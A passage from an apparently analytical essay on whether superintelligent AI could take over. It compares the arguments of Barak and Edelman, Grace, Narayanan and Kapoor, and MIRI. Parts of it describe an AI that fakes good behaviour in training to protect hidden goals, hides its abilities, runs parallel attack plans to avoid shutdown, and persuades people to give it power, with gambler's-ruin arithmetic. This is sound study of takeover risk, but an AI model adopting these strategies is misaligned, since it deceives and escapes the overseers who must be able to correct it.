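| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
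| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Leaders of large companies and members of parliament scored lower than doctors, although they earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average.

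But a low average is also what we would expect if intelligence were one useful quality among several. Suppose that the heads of large companies are the most suitable one person in a thousand, judged by a mixture of ability, ambition, connections and so on. On average, such people would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in overall suitability. If the correlation between test scores and suitability were only 0.25, their average test score would be

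0.25 × 3.4 = 0.85 standard deviations above the mean,

which is the figure in the table. The Swedish data are therefore consistent with a modest benefit from intelligence. Chief executives of larger companies also scored higher than those of smaller ones, so leaders' scores are not irrelevant to how far they get.

None of this shows how much a far larger difference in ability would matter. Grace anticipates the reply that all humans are close together in ability, and answers that the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, which is a large gap compared with the range below human players. People do differ widely at chess, but the best engines are still far better than the best humans.

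### Can people with AI tools keep up?

People would have AI too, so Grace, like Barak and Edelman, compares a superintelligent system with people who use the best tools available. Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They think the important question is whether the second would have a large advantage over the first.

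Grace gives three reasons why a superintelligent agent, a system that pursues goals of its own, might have an advantage over humans with tools. It could be impossible to build an equally capable tool without creating an agent. An agent can also fit each step of a project to the final goal, while a tool may have information only about its own step. Finally, using one's own ability is easier than using a tool. People who can multiply in their heads multiply more often than people who have to find a calculator.

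She thinks the last of these matters little for big decisions, because a person about to buy a house will bother to find a calculator. People with tools might therefore keep up in large one-off projects such as advanced science, but fall behind in fast conversations and rapidly changing situations. This concession is significant because cyberattacks and battles change rapidly.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to comparing AI with people who have AI, because any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in the people too. But AI systems, it notes, can also use tools and direct other AI systems.

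When a tool does nearly all the thinking, the person's job is to decide whether to accept its answer. Barak and Edelman are optimistic about this because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates can learn it. In some fields, people can be sure of an answer without understanding it. For example, a simple program can check a 17-million-line proof that nobody could read.

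There is no such program for advice about running a company or fighting a war. A government that couldn't judge its AI system's advice would have to trust the system or do without it. Grace thinks this is a serious disadvantage for AI systems, because people often can't tell what a system's goals are and will prefer a less capable but more trustworthy alternative. But a country at war will be under pressure to follow AI advice if its enemy does so and wins battles as a result.

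Tools could also turn out to have long-term goals. Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's value to come from systems that only do short tasks and have no reason to want to take over the world. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *AI will change the world but won’t take it over* replies that a system that acquired almost any long-term goal during training would have a reason to do its training tasks well, to keep its developers from changing that goal. Developers who saw only its good results couldn't tell it from a harmless tool. If such systems were common, people would be relying on tools that might help their opponent.

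### Does long-term planning reward intelligence?

Barak and Edelman think the human chief executive in their example can compete because extra intelligence is worth less the further ahead someone has to plan. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A goal is long-term if nobody can be confident that a strategy is good until it has run its course, as with making a company as valuable as possible over the next ten years.

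Beyond some point in the future, even a sophisticated forecaster predicts no better than someone using a simple rule. Barak and Edelman think this limits how useful strategies that depend on a long chain of moves and countermoves can be. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be far better than a human engineer without AI tools, but an AI chief executive to be only slightly better than a human one, if at all.

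They also give a reason why long-term planning is hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a system is rewarded only at the end of a project, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It would get through 100 steps without a dead end only 0.6% of the time (0.95^100), so it would rarely get a reward to learn from. A company can't restart a failed product launch the way a chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move.

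This is a real difficulty, but developers have found ways to reduce it. When Barak and Edelman wrote, training by trial and reward had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. MIRI points to OpenAI's o1, a later model that did more long-term planning and was more persistent than its predecessors. AI agents can now do a day's work on their own, which is much longer than a game of chess but much shorter than a ten-year strategy.

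A leader can also succeed over ten years without predicting ten years ahead, because a company can revise its plan every week. The advantage then goes to whoever notices problems first and responds best, and a fast, careful system could be very good at that. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay adds that their distinction doesn't match how people work. Mathematicians may follow a plan for decades, as they did before Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, while many companies focus mostly on next quarter's results.

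More importantly, an AI system with a mediocre long-term plan might still take power if it were good enough at each step. Breaking into a computer network and designing a weapon are short-term tasks by Barak and Edelman's definition, and they expect AI to surpass current human performance at hacking. They were sceptical about persuasion, comparing it with trying to talk a child into giving up a toy, but AI systems have since proved more persuasive than champion debaters.

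Barak and Edelman answer that people would have short-term AI for defence. For example, it could help engineers prove that far more software is secure. Their case then depends less on chaos than on whether defenders get equally good tools and use them in time.

### Is power a different thing from intelligence?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate gives intelligence too much weight. They think the concept has "clouded our ability to reason clearly" about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), so they prefer to discuss capability and power separately. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. In their view, humans have become powerful by developing technology, and AI is one more technology that can make them more powerful. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing AI.

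In his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability. People are limited by computation in chess, by existing knowledge in medical research, and by limits inherent to the task in writing, which more thinking wouldn't remove. A machine that thinks faster helps most with tasks like chess, and he believes most tasks aren't like chess.

Narayanan uses radiology as his case study. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades, although Narayanan knows of no specific ability in which radiologists do better than AI. Hospitals decide who does the job, so good performance at a task did not give software control of it.

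*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence has always been closely linked to the power to change one's environment, since people needed it to develop technology. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that the world's most powerful people are not its cleverest. They can hire the cleverest, though, and if an AI system could hire people with powerful families or a talent for politics, it wouldn't need those advantages itself.

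To hire anyone, though, a superintelligent system would need money and the freedom to spend it. Grace expects the money AI systems earn to go to their owners. If AI systems could not own property, vote or sign contracts, they might be much cleverer than people and still have little control. A system could get round these rules by stealing money or working through a human ally, but it would have to avoid getting caught.

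Grace also argues that the case for AI takeover proves too much, because a similar argument would apply to corporations. A large corporation can do things that no individual can, pursues goals that differ from those of most people, and seeks money and influence. Corporations cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects them to wipe out humanity. Someone could reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes, and whose own thinking limits the corporation's. Grace accepts that such differences may exist, but then the argument for AI takeover has to rely on them explicitly. For example, an AI system that needed thousands of willing human employees would be much more like a corporation than one that could do everything with copies of itself.

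### Why MIRI expects an overwhelming advantage

MIRI does not expect a close contest. It quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook and asks people to imagine the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than humans. MIRI thinks the weaker side would do even worse in the real world than in chess, because so many more kinds of move are possible that people could anticipate a hundred ways a system might attack and still miss the one it chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "We'd Lose". In the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call any attempt to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI "a dicey affair".

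A human given a large enough head start can beat even the best chess engine, and humans start with all the armies and power stations, so chess doesn't settle the question. MIRI expects a superintelligent system to have an overwhelming advantage mainly because of technology. At a minimum, MIRI pictures such a system as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about 190 years of thinking in a week. MIRI expects the result to resemble a battle between a modern army and one from the 11th century.

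This example avoids Grace's objection about lone geniuses, because a nation of scientists could build up its own stock of knowledge. But it assumes a large amount of AI labour from the start. Grace thinks AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The outcome would depend partly on how quickly AI labour grew and on how much of it people could keep working on tasks they had chosen.

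MIRI concedes that a civilisation that thinks 10,000 times faster can't necessarily invent things 10,000 times faster, because it still has to wait for tests. If tests made up 1% of the work of developing a technology, the civilisation would need almost two years, rather than a week, to make 190 years of progress. That would still be enough to overwhelm an opponent progressing at the normal rate, but the advantage shrinks quickly as tests take up more of the work.

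MIRI replies that clever designers can reduce the number of tests they need. Google's programmers test several designs a day because testing costs them little, while the designers of a space probe plan carefully and use simulations to avoid expensive trials. A mind that found every test slow would plan every project as carefully as a space probe. It might also prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, because small-scale experiments can be much faster.

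Simulation works well for space probes because physicists know the laws of motion very accurately. Nobody can simulate a human body or a government nearly as well, so a superintelligent system might have to experiment to learn how either would respond. MIRI and its critics disagree about how much of this experimenting it could avoid, and this is one of their most important disagreements. The evidence from drug development, where trials still take years, favours the critics. Computer code and some areas of engineering are much closer to MIRI's example of space probes.

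MIRI also expects a superintelligent system to hide its abilities until it can win, and to prepare several attacks at once, only one of which has to work. Suppose it has 20 plans, each with a 5% chance of success. If they are independent and it tries them all at the same time, it has a 64% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.95^20). If instead it has to try them one after another, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting people who then shut it down, its chance of ever succeeding is less than 10%, however many plans it has:

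0.05/(1 − 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.095.

The number of plans therefore matters much less if people can detect failed attempts and respond in time. A system could avoid giving them that time by acting on every plan at once, but preparations for 20 plans might be harder to hide than those for one.

### What is a small edge worth?

Humans might also lose to a system only slightly better than they are. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* describes the arguments on both sides of the debate as bad, but still says AI is likely to kill or disempower nearly everyone unless people design it not to, or never build it.

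Grace separates two claims about how control might change over time. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to gain even more. The second is that the more intelligent side will gain control even if it starts with less. She knows of no good reason to believe either. The gambler's ruin, a standard problem in probability theory, shows one set of conditions under which the second claim would be true. It is only an illustration, because no one can measure each side's resources or skill this way in a real conflict.

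Suppose there are 100 units of resources, of which an AI system has 10 and humans have 90. In each round, the winner takes one unit from the loser, and they continue until one side has everything. If the system has a chance p of winning each round and starts with i units out of N,

chance that the system wins everything = (1 − r^i)/(1 − r^N), where r = (1 − p)/p.

When p is above one half, r^i is the chance that the system eventually loses all its units to an opponent who can never run out. The denominator accounts for the possibility that humans run out first. If p is exactly one half, the formula doesn't work, and the system's chance of winning is i/N, or 10%.

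With p = 0.51, r is about 0.961. Then r^10 is 0.670 and r^100 is 0.018, so the system's chance is 0.330/0.982, or about 34%. The table also shows the results when each round is for 10 units instead of one.

| System's chance of winning a round | Chance of winning everything, one unit per round | Chance of winning everything, ten units per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 51% | 34% | 12% |
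| 52% | 55% | 14% |
| 55% | 87% | 21% |
| 60% | 98% | 34% |

A small edge matters a lot because it adds up over many rounds. If the system has a 55% chance of winning each round, the contest lasts about 770 rounds on average. The system benefits from a long series of small contests, such as trades in a market, while humans would do better with a few large ones. If each round were played for ten units, the system would lose everything in the first round 45% of the time.

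Humans' larger share of the resources gives them little protection in the long version. Even if they had a million units instead of 90, at 55% the system would still have about an 87% chance of winning. Its starting position matters much more. With one unit instead of 10, it would have only an 18% chance, because a short run of bad luck would eliminate it. In this model, humans have the best chance of stopping a slightly more skilled opponent while it has very few resources.

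### What does the gambler's ruin leave out?

The model's most important simplification is that the richer side has no advantage within a round. In a real battle or price war, resources help to decide who wins. If humans' greater resources gave them a 51% chance of winning each round despite their lower skill, the system's chance of winning a round would fall from 51% to 49%, and its chance of winning everything would fall from 34% to about 0.9%. A lasting edge is decisive in the model, but the model doesn't establish which side would have that edge once resources count.

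It also assumes that one side can gain only what the other loses, but people and AI systems could both benefit from trade. Under the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone less able, because each can concentrate on what they do relatively well. MIRI replies that the law offers no protection when the stronger side can gain more by taking the weaker side's resources. People didn't keep trading with horses after they had cars. The comparison is imperfect because horses never owned anything or agreed to a trade, whereas people own nearly everything an AI system would need and can defend it. That gives a system a reason to cooperate as long as it would lose a lot by fighting, but the reason would weaken if it could build its own power stations and factories.

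Outside games, opponents can also change the rules. A legislature could ban AI systems from owning companies, and engineers could disconnect a power station from the internet. Such changes can make an AI system less likely to win later contests, or keep it out of them entirely. The system might also change the rules in its favour, by persuading legislators or inventing a weapon that nobody had planned for.

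Finally, gamblers in the model can't quit early. If people could end the contest as soon as the system had doubled its resources from 10 units to 20, they would lose at most 10 of their 90 units, however skilled the system was. In practice, they would have to switch the system off or cut off its resources, and companies and governments everywhere would have to cooperate. MIRI wants governments to prepare an "off switch" for advanced AI projects, but warns that one cautious developer can't stop the others, and that shutting AI down will become more expensive as the economy comes to depend on it.

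People would also need to know how much a system had gained. If MIRI is right that a capable system would hide its gains, they might not realise that it had 20 units until it had far more. Grace describes a different danger, in which everyone knows that AI systems want power and keeps them from getting much of it, but the systems can still talk to people and are very persuasive. People might then hand over power willingly, moved by claims that AI systems are an oppressed minority who suffer.
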